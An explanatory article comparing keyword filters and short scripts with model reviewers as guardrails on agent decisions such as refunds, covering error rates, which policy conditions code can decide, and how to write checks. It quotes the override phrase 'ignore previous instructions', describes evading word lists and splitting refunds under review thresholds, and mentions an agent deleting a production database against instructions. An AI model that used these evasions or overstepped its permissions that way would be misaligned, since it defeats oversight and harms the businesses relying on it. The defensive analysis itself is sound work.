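# Keyword filters and simple scripts as guardrails on automated decisions, compared with model-based review

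## The checks and the two kinds of error

In an automated decision workflow, a language model proposes or makes decisions that have effects outside the conversation. It may approve refunds, run commands on a server, update medical records or sort incoming documents. A model that works in steps and acts through software tools is usually called an agent. Organisations that run these workflows commonly add guardrails, which are checks that can stop, hold or flag a proposed decision before it takes effect.

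A rule-based check is a guardrail made of fixed code, so the same input always produces the same verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) defines such a check as one controlled by configuration and code rather than a model's judgment. Rule-based checks include keyword filters, which flag text containing listed words or patterns, and short scripts that compare a number with a limit or one field with another. The alternative is a model reviewer, which is a language model or trained classifier that judges another model's proposed decision. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between "symbolic" and "neural" guardrails. They argue that when code can express a requirement, it can rule out a violation altogether, while a model reviewer can only make the violation less likely.

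### From request to effect

In an invented example, an online shop lets an agent handle refunds. A customer writes that her kettle stopped working the second time she used it, adds that her son may have filled it past the line, and asks for her money back. The agent looks up order 4417 and finds a $48 kettle that arrived twelve days ago. Shop policy allows refunds within thirty days unless the customer damaged the goods. The agent then proposes an action, a call to the refund tool with an order number, an amount and a reason, but it swaps two digits and enters $84. If nothing stops the call, the payment system sends the money and the agent confirms the refund to the customer.

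A check can sit on the input (the customer's message, before the agent starts), the proposed action (the call to the refund tool, before it runs) or the output (the note, before the customer gets it). OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, describes all three. The check on the action is the most useful here, because an input check runs before there is an amount to examine, and an output check can hold back the note only after the $84 has gone. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the effect. One reason is that its toolkit runs input checks only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer, so neither would cover a refund specialist in the middle.

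Terms vary between companies. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the checks on a coding agent, uses "input layer" for a scan of whatever the agent's tools return, and "output layer" for a classifier that examines each action before it runs. In the refund example, Anthropic's "output" is the proposed action. The agent's input also includes more than the customer's message, since order notes and attached files can carry text that somebody else wrote.

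### One refund, three checks

The simplest check is a word list applied to the customer's message. Google Cloud provides one in its tool for building conversational agents, which can match whole words, any mention of a phrase, or a regular expression (a pattern such as "any sixteen digits in a row"). The shop's list might hold "chargeback", "lawyer" and "ignore previous instructions". The kettle message contains none of these, so it passes. The list can't catch the wrong amount because it is never applied to the amount. Such a list is more likely to catch the message in a diagram in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, where a user tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions and refund $1000. In that diagram, the message must pass a blocklist, pattern checks, a length limit and several model classifiers before any refund function runs.

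A script that checks the proposed action uses a few fields: the proposed refund, the amount paid on order 4417, any sum already refunded, and the customer's account number. It stops the refund because the proposed $84 is more than the $48 paid. It would have allowed a $48 refund regardless of who broke the kettle. Hong and colleagues describe a similar check for an airline agent, which confirms that the user owns the ticket before a cancellation goes through.

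Only the model reviewer can assess the remark that the son "may have filled it past the line." It receives the message, the order, the policy and the proposed action, and is asked whether the refund fits the policy. Two experienced members of staff could well disagree about whether the remark means that the customer damaged the goods, and OpenAI lists refund approval among the decisions that involve nuanced judgment. The model would probably notice the $84 as well, though that check only requires subtraction and doesn't need a language model.

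The most direct comparison of speed comes from checks on computer commands, not refunds. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) timed several checks on the actions of software agents. A list of fifty patterns took a median of 0.03 to 0.05 milliseconds per action, a full engine of 170 rules took about 2 milliseconds, and a general-purpose language model reached over the network took about 1.3 seconds. For 10,000 refunds a day, the total waiting time would be about half a second, twenty seconds and three and a half hours, respectively. A customer who expects a refund within the week will not notice a 1.3-second delay, but it would severely slow a coding agent that issues several commands a second.

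*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of coding-agent runs, puts the running cost of pattern matching at zero per query. Among the model reviewers tested, the largest cost fifty times as much as a small one and caught slightly fewer of the faulty runs, 93% against 95%. These costs exclude the staff time spent writing and updating rules.

The word list and the script give the same answer every time if the order record and the rules stay the same, but a model reviewer may not. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, gave four models identical comparisons ten times, with the model version fixed and the temperature (the setting that governs randomness in word choice) at zero. Verdicts still flipped, at rates from 0.13% to about 10% depending on the model. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two small OpenAI models on 29 deliberately close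 pairs of answers. At the default temperature, around 14% of verdicts went against the same model's usual answer, and setting the temperature to zero reduced the flips but did not eliminate them. Both studies asked which of two answers was better, and neither tested approvals, so the percentages do not transfer to refunds.

The pattern behind them probably does. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how far a model's word probabilities drift between runs, and found that the drift hardly matters when the probability is near 0 or 1 but matters a good deal between 0.2 and 0.8. A model should therefore refuse every time to refund a kettle in perfect order on day 200, but its decision on the overfilled kettle could change from one run to the next. Fixed code is consistent but can still be wrong. For example, a script with a mistyped refund window rejects the same valid refunds every day.

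### Four outcomes and three rates

Suppose the shop's agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and 100 of them are faulty, because the amount is wrong, the money would go to the wrong person, or the policy forbids the refund. The shop puts a layer of rules in front of the payment system. The layer catches 40% of the faulty decisions and flags 1% of the sound ones. Every decision then ends in one of four ways.

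| | Check blocks it | Check lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty decision | 40 (catches) | 60 (misses) | 100 |
| Sound decision | 99 (false alarms) | 9,801 (correct passes) | 9,900 |
| Total | 139 | 9,861 | 10,000 |

The false alarm rate is the share of sound decisions that the check flags, 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The miss rate is the share of faulty decisions that it lets through, 60 out of 100, or 60%. Block precision is the share of blocked decisions that were faulty, 40 out of 139, or 29%. All three require a reference label for each decision, which is the answer that whoever does the counting takes as correct. Real shops don't have the complete table, so they must estimate the rates from samples.

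People easily confuse the false alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false. In this example they are 1% and 71%. The check is wrong about very few of the sound decisions, but there are 99 times as many sound decisions as faulty ones, and 1% of a large number outweighs 40% of a small one. If *p* is the share of decisions that are faulty, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

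block precision = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Reducing false alarms would raise the layer's precision more than catching more faults would. If the layer caught all 100 faults, its precision would rise only to 50%. If it still caught 40% of faults but its false alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, its precision would rise to 80%. Precision falls when faults become rarer, so the layer can look worse just because the agent has improved. If the agent made only 10 faulty decisions a day, the same layer would catch 4 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, and 4% of its blocks would be right.

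The effect has long been familiar in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, about twenty of which come from intruders. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false alarm rate must be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson worried that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

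Test sets with equal numbers of good and bad cases make alerts look more reliable than they would be where faults are rare. On such a set, the model reviewer in *StepShield* caught 95.4% of faulty runs and flagged 5.6% of clean ones, so about 94% of its alerts were right. Felicia and colleagues then recalculated for a stream in which 8.1% of runs are faulty, and the figure fell to 60%. For a guard built from 847 patterns, it was 9%. If a reviewer with the model's two rates worked in the shop, where 1% of decisions are faulty, only 15% of its blocks would be right. That is half the precision of the shop's crude rule layer, although the reviewer would catch more than twice as many faults. The rates come from coding agents and don't show how well a model would judge refunds, but precision depends on the share of faulty cases in the same way for any kind of decision.

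The type of check also doesn't determine which error it will make. *StepShield*'s pattern guard flagged 78% of clean runs and missed 14% of faulty ones, while Yang's list of fifty patterns had no false alarms and miss rates of 85% to 88%. The results differ partly because Yang's list names a few notorious commands, while *StepShield*'s larger guard matches code that also appears in ordinary work. They also differ partly because *StepShield* scores a whole run of about a dozen steps, any of which can set off the alarm, while Yang scores single actions.

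Overall accuracy is an even poorer guide. The shop's layer correctly classifies 9,841 of 10,000 decisions, or 98.4%, but accuracy would be 99% with no check.

How many false alarms a workflow can tolerate depends on what happens after a block. Anthropic reports a false alarm rate of 0.4% on real traffic and says this "sounds small" but would be a serious problem in long tasks if every false alarm ended the session. In its design, the agent is told why the action was refused and tries another way, so a false alarm leads to one retry. If the shop sends each blocked refund to a person who spends five minutes on it, 139 blocks a day take nearly twelve hours to review, and 99 customers with valid claims have to wait.

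### Honest error and deliberate evasion

The 100 faulty refunds may all be accidents, or some may be caused by people trying to get the money. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a harmful action. It can be overeager and go beyond what the user allowed, make an honest mistake, pursue a goal of its own, or follow a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in something the agent reads. Hong and colleagues point out that a rule such as "refunds above $50 require approval" looks the same whether the threat is a slip or an attack. But a check can be much better at enforcing the rule against one than against the other.

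Evasion affects word lists most. A customer who wants to redirect the agent can replace "ignore previous instructions" with one of many paraphrases. Yang gives an equivalent for computer commands: a script can store the name of the delete command in a variable and then call the variable, which deletes the same files although the listed pattern never appears in the text. But only about 15% of the 630 scenarios in Yang's larger test involved any disguise, so at least two-thirds of the dangerous actions that the fifty patterns missed were undisguised actions that the list didn't cover.

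The script that compares amounts is harder to evade, provided it takes the price from the order database and not from anything the customer wrote. But someone who learns that refunds above $50 go to a human reviewer can ask for $30 twice, and a script that checks each request separately will pass both.

Sometimes a sound decision and a faulty one look identical. Yang's second *AgentTrust* paper (2026) separates dangers that show in the text of a command from dangers that depend on intent, such as a data transfer that may be routine reporting or theft. Extra hand-written rules raised accuracy on unfamiliar cases from 48% to 56%, but did not help in the categories that depend on intent. In the shop, a customer whose parcel never came and a customer who pretends it never came can send the same message, word for word. A model reviewer with only that message and the order record can do no better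 than a word list. To tell the two apart, it needs other facts, such as the courier's delivery scan or the customer's earlier claims.

Model reviewers can also be manipulated by text an attacker writes, because they base their decisions on language. Anthropic therefore gives its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, and withholds the agent's own prose and the results of its tools.

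For the same reason, a check's miss rate on accidental faults is a poor predictor of its miss rate under attack. Accidental faults fall into the gaps in a check only by chance, while an attacker looks for those gaps and will reuse any wording that gets through. If the check is fixed code, that wording will keep getting through until someone changes the rules.

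## Deciding which requirements a script can settle

In a shop's refund policy, a script can check the thirty-day limit but not whether the customer damaged the goods, so no single check suits the whole policy. The first step in building checks is to split the written policy into single conditions and identify which ones fixed code could decide. A decidable requirement is a condition that code can decide from stated facts, without interpretation.

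Rhodes (2026) points out in *Not Self-Decidable* that whether a condition is decidable has little to do with how hard it is for a person to check. Adding up four hundred invoice lines is tedious for a person, but a script can do it exactly. No fixed procedure identifies rude replies in general, even though anyone can tell that "get lost" is a rude reply to a customer.

### From a policy to single conditions

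In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) turned the contributor guidelines of twelve open-source software projects into checks on coding agents. A language model, Claude Opus 5, split the guidelines into single obligations, each with a situation in which it applies and a behaviour it requires. For example, one project's rule applies when the agent makes a commit, and requires the first line of the commit message (the note that accompanies a code change) to be at most 71 characters long. If the agent makes no commit, the check returns "not applicable", so the agent gets no credit for following a rule that never applied.

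For each obligation, they then asked what a check would have to read to find the answer, and what would count as a failure. By their test, a failure condition is still undefined if describing it takes a word such as "reasonably", "usually" or "appropriate". The evidence can be a finished record, a comparison of two states, or a log of what the agent did. In the shop, the refund amount is in a record, but checking whether the agent looked up the order before promising the refund requires a log.

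The guidelines yielded 1,759 obligations, and 989 of them passed both questions. The other 770 left no evidence, depended on a reviewer's opinion or concerned somebody other than the contributor. Of the 989, Dang and colleagues set aside 166 that were only recommendations and wrote checks for the remaining 823.

Rhodes gives an example from finance, where a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A script can check this deadline using two timestamps and a calendar of public holidays, but only after someone has fixed the event that starts the three days. If that event is the firm "becoming aware" of the conflict, a person has to record when it happened.

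A script can't judge whether a conflict of interest is material. It can only look for a stand-in, such as the word "conflict" in the disclosure. An adviser who owns $200 of shares in a company she recommends has a conflict, and so does one whose husband runs the company. Whether a client would care depends on the size of the interest, the advice and the client. It makes sense to have a script count the days and a person or a model reviewer decide whether the conflict is material.

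Lawyers call this division rules versus standards. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) gives the example of a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, which is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) says that a rule's content is decided before people act, and a standard's afterwards, when somebody judges what they did. Rules usually take more work to write but less to apply. That favours rules when the same question comes up often, as the shop's thirty-day question does, 10,000 times a day.

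Kaplow also discusses the standard complaint that rules cover some harmless conduct and leave out some harmful conduct. In a workflow, these are false alarms and misses. Standards avoid this rigidity, but judges can interpret them differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five models applied 56 written principles for AI behaviour to test scenarios. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios.

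### The cost of sorting a condition wrongly

Suppose the firm gives the question of materiality to a script, which passes any disclosure that mentions a conflict. The log then shows a pass for every such disclosure, although nobody has assessed whether it covers the conflicts that matter. Rhodes calls this error over-claiming, because the designer has claimed that code can settle something it can't. The violations it lets through are silent, since a wrong pass looks the same as a right one. (A stand-in that is too strict would produce false alarms instead, and those at least draw complaints.)

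The opposite error is under-claiming, which means using a model to check a requirement that a script could settle. The firm pays for a model call, and waits a second or so, to learn whether Thursday is within three business days of Monday. This waste is easy to see because anyone can count the calls.

Rhodes uses a simple model to compare the number of model calls with the number of empty verdicts, meaning verdicts on questions that nobody considered. Let *N* be the number of conditions to assess in a day, *q* the share that goes to code, and *f* the share of those that needed judgment. The firm then pays for *N*(1 − *q*) model calls and records *Nqf* empty verdicts. With 10,000 conditions, *q* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1, it pays for 4,000 calls and records 600 empty verdicts. A more cautious sorting with *q* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.01 would require 7,000 calls and leave 30 empty verdicts.

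Sorting errors also accumulate within a rule, because its verdict is reliable only if every condition is sorted correctly. If each condition has a 95% chance of being sorted correctly and the errors are independent, a rule with ten conditions has only about a 60% chance of having them all sorted correctly.

Developers write many requirements into the agent's own instructions and hope that it complies, instead of having a script or a reviewer check them. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. Code can enforce a strict requirement, such as a list of forbidden words, but a fuzzy one, such as "prevent hateful speech," needs a model. It is a mistake to rely on instructions to enforce a strict requirement. Baracaldo attributes a well-known accident to this mistake, in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database after clear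 instructions to change nothing. Code can decide whether an agent may write to a database, as ordinary access controls have long done.

### How much of a policy is decidable

Hong and colleagues tried to count how many requirements a script can settle. They first reviewed 80 sets of test tasks for the safety and security of agents and found that 61% stated no requirements. Only five gave the agent general rules precise enough to verify. From those five they took the policies of an airline booking agent and an in-car voice assistant. They also wanted a medical example but had no suitable policy, so they had GPT-5.2 write 50 requirements for an agent that handles medical records. An automated hazard analysis, also run with a language model, supplied 38 more.

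Hong and colleagues removed sentences that only gave information or that no agent could fulfil, then judged by hand whether code could enforce each remaining requirement. They considered six types of check. By their count, code could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for the airline agent, 17 of 18 for the in-car assistant and 34 of 57 for the medical agent, or 93 of 126 (74%) in total.

| Type of check | What the code does | Airline example |
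|---|---|---|
| API validation | Compares a tool call with stored records before the call runs | Refuse to cancel a flight that has already departed |
| Schema constraint | Rejects output that has the wrong form | Accept only a well-formed call to an airline tool or a message to the user |
| User confirmation | Asks the user directly, without relying on the model to ask | Require a click before a cancellation |
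| Response template | Replaces the model's wording with fixed text | Show a standard summary after a cancellation |
| Temporal logic | Enforces an order of tool calls | Block every other tool until the user has logged in |
| Information flow | Tracks where data comes from and where it may go | Keep other passengers' details away from the agent |

The first four types take little work to build, and they cover 95% of the enforceable requirements. API validation alone covers 81% of the airline agent's enforceable requirements, 65% of the in-car assistant's and 47% of the medical agent's. Only five requirements, all for the medical agent, needed temporal logic or information flow.

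Four kinds of requirement were hard to check with a script. Some concerned tone, such as the medical assistant's duty to remain neutral. Others prohibited fabrication, such as the rule that the airline agent may give only information that came from the user or its tools. Some set the order of a conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before those of the trip. The rest relied on common sense. For example, the airline agent may not offer compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it", and somebody has to decide what counts as asking explicitly.

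Code can enforce a login before anything else, but not the order of two questions. The likely reason is that a login is a tool call, which leaves a definite record, while a question is text that the agent can phrase in many ways.

The 74% is probably high for an ordinary company handbook, because Hong and colleagues chose the airline and in-car policies for being verifiable. They also asked GPT-5.2 for verifiable rules, but the medical policy was still the least enforceable of the three. Without it, the share would be 86% (59 of 69). Some rules counted as enforceable can only be enforced after an expert supplies the facts. When Hong and colleagues built checks to test agents with and without them, they had to leave out ten of the 34 medical checks, which needed specialist knowledge such as the right dosage unit for each drug. They regard 74% as a lower bound for these three policies, since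 other kinds of check may exist.

Counting requirements also gives each one the same weight. If the shop's policy had twenty conditions and a script could settle nineteen of them, most disputes could still be about the twentieth, which depends on who broke the kettle.

### Rewording a requirement

A designer can often change a condition so that a script can settle it. Hong and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. The stronger one is to redesign the workflow so that the requirement can't be broken. For example, one agent collects the customer's details and then passes them to another agent, which asks about the trip, so the questions always come in the right order. The weaker one is to replace the requirement with a narrower one. For example, the airline could block its compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A script can check that, but a customer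 who clearly asks in other words, such as "I'd like some money back for the hotel", would get nothing.

The shop could similarly refuse refunds on any used goods. The check would then need only one field instead of a judgment about damage. But the rule would also turn away anyone whose kettle failed on its second use, even though the original policy is there to protect such customers.

Accountants have long faced this problem with materiality. In the 1990s, some companies and auditors treated an error in a financial statement as immaterial if it was below 5%. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, accepted the threshold as a first step but not as a substitute for judgment. An error of 4% can turn a loss into a profit, hide a missed forecast or trigger a manager's bonus. The bulletin also warned about managers who exploit a fixed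 threshold by keeping misstatements just below it. A firm that defined a material conflict of interest as one worth more than $10,000 would face the same problems.

Testing for a visible trace of a requirement, rather than the requirement itself, sometimes loses very little accuracy. Of the 823 checks that Dang and colleagues produced, 294 settle their condition exactly, and the other 529 test for a visible trace of what the guideline requires. One project, Django, asks for commit messages in the past tense that end with a full stop. The full stop is easy to check. For the tense, the check accepts a leading verb that ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms. A reader who went through 3,661 messages agreed with the check on all but 14. In 13 of those, the check had accepted the word "Fixed" in a standard prefix although the description after it was in the imperative.

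Other traces are less exact. One check identifies code copied from elsewhere by its folder, so it misses copied code in any other folder. Dang and colleagues add a note to every approximate check, stating which trace it uses and in which direction it can err. This practice takes little effort and is worth adopting, because later readers of the code can't otherwise tell a deliberate approximation from an exact rule.

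*TellOnce* (2026) describes a stricter system, which turns a user's corrections of a coding agent into lasting rules. It never simplifies a rule just to make it easier to verify. It activates a check only if the check's results match the labels on a set of test cases. If a rule is clear but has no reliable check, the system gives it to the agent as guidance. It does not use ambiguous rules.

### Can models do the sorting?

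One person could sort the shop's twenty conditions in an afternoon. Rhodes is concerned with firms that receive so many rules from outside that software would have to sort them while the agent is running. The obvious method is to ask a language model which conditions need a judge.

To test this, Rhodes gave 832 conditions to four models: Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Each model labelled every condition as decidable or needing judgment. The set included clear cases at both extremes, as well as 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokers, and 73 from the rules of a working credit agent. The rest were synthetic.

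Rhodes measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance. If *a* is the share of items on which they agree and *e* is the share expected by chance, then

kappa = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Pairs of models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the clear cases and between 0.20 and 0.50 on the regulatory text. GPT-4o and Llama had the lowest score. GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 conditions decidable by code and Llama called 145 decidable, with 39 in common. They gave the same label to 123 conditions, or 53.2%, but chance alone would produce 41.8% agreement at those rates, so their kappa is 0.20. Much of the gap comes from the models' different thresholds for calling a condition decidable, since Llama accepted nearly every condition that GPT-4o did.

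The next table shows the errors behind these scores.

| Model | Regulatory text: judgment conditions given to code | Regulatory text: decidable conditions given to a judge | Credit agent's rules: judgment conditions given to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 37% | 24% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |

On regulatory text, GPT-4o was the safest but most wasteful choice. On the credit agent's rules, it over-claimed more than the other three models, so its caution with statutes would have been a poor reason for a firm to choose it. All four models over-claimed more on the agent's rules than on the statutes. Rhodes suggests that these rules look mechanical because they mention named fields. One of them forbids the agent to set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A script can easily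 read the field, but deciding whether the customer gave explicit consent may take judgment.

Clearer instructions did not solve the problem. Rhodes wrote a longer prompt with a decision procedure and eight worked examples, and the share of EU AI Act conditions on which the models split fell from 65% to 34%. But on the 71 regulatory conditions where the new prompt brought the models into agreement, the agreed label was right only 58% of the time. Always answering "decidable" would have been right 75% of the time. With eight different but equally correct examples, the agreed label was right 76% of the time. Nearly all the mistakes were under-claims, which are expensive but don't let violations through. On the credit agent's rules, the longer prompt left the share of split conditions unchanged.

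The error rates are less reliable than the kappa scores because a language model assigned the reference labels for the regulatory text. Rhodes therefore had one person sort 53 FINRA rules without seeing any model's answers. Agreement between the models was again low, with kappa between 0.34 and 0.48, but the finding that models err in opposite directions did not hold up. Every model leaned towards caution, giving 45% to 85% of the decidable rules to a judge and only 3% to 18% of the others to code. Rhodes thinks the difference arose because the person sorted whole rules rather than single conditions.

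The figures for the credit agent are even less reliable. They depend on only 24 conditions that need judgment, and the agent's developers had marked 20 of those as needing both code and judgment. Counting those 20 as decidable would leave only four.

Most of the models are also old; GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024. Rhodes later added a small model trained to reason before answering, which classified 96% of the credit agent's conditions as decidable, but at 14 billion parameters it is a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. The work by Dang and colleagues is more encouraging. Claude Opus 5 both sorted the conditions and coded the checks, and when two engineers examined 150 of the 823 checks, they accepted about 87%, weighted by project size. The main fault was that checks applied to more cases than their guidelines covered. The engineers saw only conditions already classified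 as checkable, so their audit can't show how many checkable conditions the model wrongly rejected.

### Nominating a rule and testing its check

Rhodes's remedy is a procedure called COVER, in which the models only propose. Several models label each condition independently, and those that all of them call decidable are tried first. A model then writes the check, which consists of a few named facts to read from the record of the agent's action and a rule that code applies to them. The check takes over from the judge only if it passes four tests:

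- **Structure:** it must not simply hand the original question back to a model, for instance by asking for a single fact called "disclosure is adequate".
- **Groundedness:** it must read fields that the surrounding software fills in and the agent can't write.
- **Sensitivity:** changing one of the facts must be able to change the verdict.
- **Invariance:** rewording the record without changing its meaning must leave the verdict alone.

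A check for the three-day deadline should pass, because it reads two timestamps from the firm's systems, moving one of them by a week reverses the verdict, and the wording around them doesn't matter. A check that reads "customer_consent_logged" fails on groundedness. The agent fills in that field itself, so the check would confirm only that the agent had recorded consent. Any condition that fails stays with the judge.

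Before settling on these tests, Rhodes tried a more obvious one, accepting a check if its verdicts matched those of a reference model. This measured whether the check was reproducible. Checks that matched the reference model well in early cases kept matching it in later ones, but their conditions were not consistently more likely to be decidable. If the reference model wrongly treats a judgment as mechanical, a check that makes the same mistake will pass.

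The trial of COVER gives little reason to think that its four tests sort conditions better than a unanimous vote does. On the credit agent's 73 conditions, unanimous agreement alone admitted 41, of which 34 were decidable. The full procedure admitted 20, of which 17 were decidable. Precision therefore rose only from 83% to 85%, a difference that one more error would reverse. The tests removed five of the seven conditions that the models had wrongly agreed on, but they also removed at least half of the 34 decidable ones. The saving in model calls fell from 56% to 27%, which Rhodes acknowledges was below the target. The trial also used invented data, consisting of 36 records of agent actions.

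COVER can also accept a check that tests only part of its condition. One of the credit agent's rules contained three obligations, and the check written for it tested only one, so splitting rules carefully at the start still matters.

The evidence is better for testing the check itself, whoever sorted the requirements. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn customer-service policies into rules that block tool calls. As written, 29 of the 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of the 53 for a retailer could not have worked. The retailer's policy required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step. A simple program found such faults by comparing each rule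 with the list of tools and the inputs they accept.

That comparison can't catch a rule that is well formed but wrong. A telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the model produced a rule that forbade payment requests when a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations. The agent had sent 49 payment requests in conversations that ended successfully, and the rule would have blocked 47 of them.

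## Writing checks on actions, fields and permissions

Once a designer has established that code can check a condition, the script is usually short. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define such a script as a function that takes the name of the tool the agent is trying to call, the arguments of the call, and the current state of the database. It returns "allow", or "reject" with a reason that the agent can read. The script runs before the tool does, and it reads the records without changing them.

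In this form, the comparison that stopped the $84 refund for the $48 kettle takes one line:

```
reject if refund.amount + order.already_refunded > order.amount_paid
```

This catches every refund that exceeds what the customer paid, as long as the order record is right. It passes every smaller refund.

The designer must also decide what happens when the script fails, for instance because the order database doesn't respond. Reddy and colleagues let the call through, so that bugs in their scripts couldn't block sound actions. Yang's *AgentTrust* holds the action for review instead. For refunds, holding is the better default, because a crashed script that lets everything through looks like a working script that found nothing wrong.

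### Form and existence

A schema describes the form that a call must have, and a schema check compares the call with it:

```
reject if a required field is missing, has the wrong type,
          or holds a value outside its permitted list
```

*Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes a check of this kind that software builds from each tool's specification. If a call fails the check, the model gets a list of the faults and can repair the call, which must then pass the same check. In the shop, a schema check would catch a refund with no order number, or one with "forty-eight" where a number belongs. It would pass the $84 because that is a valid number.

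Software can also apply the schema earlier, by restricting the model's word choice as it writes, so that a malformed call can't occur. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect on a standard test of tool calling. Llama and Mistral models already wrote valid calls every time, and the restriction changed their share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points. For a small Qwen model, the share of valid calls rose by 15.5 points, but the share of correct calls rose by only 5.5.

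Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, shows that output can fit a schema and still be wrong. Li gave four open models 300 restaurant orders each, such as "two vegan bowls, only one with avocado", and required output in a fixed schema. Every output from all four models fitted the schema, but the strongest model got only 81% of the orders exactly right, two others got 31% and 36%, and the smallest got 2%. In 42% of cases, the smallest model also accepted orders that the restaurant should never have made. When a customer with a peanut allergy asked for satay noodles, it wrote a valid order for them. The strongest model made no such mistake when required to use the schema, so the danger depends heavily on the model.

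An existence lookup catches some of what a schema lets through:

```
reject if order_id not in orders
```

One of Li's customers asked for a burger with pineapple, which the menu didn't offer, and a Qwen model accepted the order. Across the four models, about 16% of cases contained an item or extra that the restaurant didn't sell, and a menu lookup would have stopped them. But a lookup passes any order number that exists, including another customer's. It also catches nothing when the agent doesn't invent things. Reddy and colleagues ran an existence check on 200 multi-step tasks and it flagged nothing, because the agent's mistakes were mostly calls in the wrong sequence or calls that didn't fit the current state of the system.

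### Comparison with the records

An ownership check compares the person making the request with the person named in the record:

```
reject if order.customer_id != session.customer_id
```

If both values come from systems that the agent can't write to, this check rules out a refund on a stranger's order, but it still passes someone who has logged in with a stolen password. Hong and colleagues built their ownership check for an airline by adding a user ID to the cancellation tool's inputs, and the agent had to fill in that ID. An agent that copied the owner's ID from the ticket would pass, so the login session is a safer source for the customer's identity.

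Reddy and colleagues provide the best evidence on how well individual comparisons of this kind work. They used 50 simulated airline tasks in which the tools carry out any well-formed call. The cancellation tool, for example, checks that a booking exists and then cancels it, even if the fare rules forbid that. The only protection is the agent's obedience to a written policy. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database in an incorrect state without producing an error message.

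They wrote five scripts and compared each block with a reference solution for the task.

| Script | What it blocks | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that the fare, timing, insurance or flight status makes ineligible | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent has not looked up | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for bags, or removing them against policy | 42 | 2 (5%) |
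| Basic economy | Breaches of the rules for the cheapest fare | 18 | 15 (83%) |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

Forty of the baggage script's 42 blocks stopped an update that the reference solution makes. The scoring is still a little generous, because it counts a block as correct if the reference solution avoids the same change, even when that change was allowed but unnecessary.

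Four of the scripts together (all but basic economy) raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with fifteen new runs per task produced almost the same gain. Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation script. When Reddy and colleagues removed that script from the full set of five, task success fell by 2 points. Removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points, including the passenger-count script, whose nine blocks were all correct. With so few blocks, that increase may be due to chance, but correctly blocking an action also doesn't complete the task. In one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and never found a permitted plan.

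The cancellation script was most useful in a task where the customer gives a false time to make an ineligible booking look eligible. Agents with the script handled the task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without it in at most 1 of 16. More instructions would probably not have helped, because the agent already had the rule but was wrong about the facts.

A stronger model, GPT-5.2, still attempted blocked changes in 43 of 250 runs. The scripts raised its success rate from 61% to 72%, though Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that trial. In a retail version of the test, the shop's tools already refused forbidden changes, so the scripts did not help. Success fell from 40 to 37 of 64 runs, largely because one script had a bug that blocked corrected attempts. If the designer can change the tool, the rule belongs inside it, because a separate script only adds another place for mistakes.

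### Order of steps

Some rules concern what has to happen before an action. A company's travel manual might require a distance check before any booking:

```
reject book_trip(x, y) unless check_distance(x, y) has already run
```

This rule catches every skipped check, provided the script keeps a separate record for each route. Otherwise, a distance check for Toronto to Chicago would also allow a booking from Toronto to Montreal. The rule doesn't catch an agent that runs the check and ignores the result. If the manual also forbids flights under 500 kilometres, the script needs a second rule that reads the distance.

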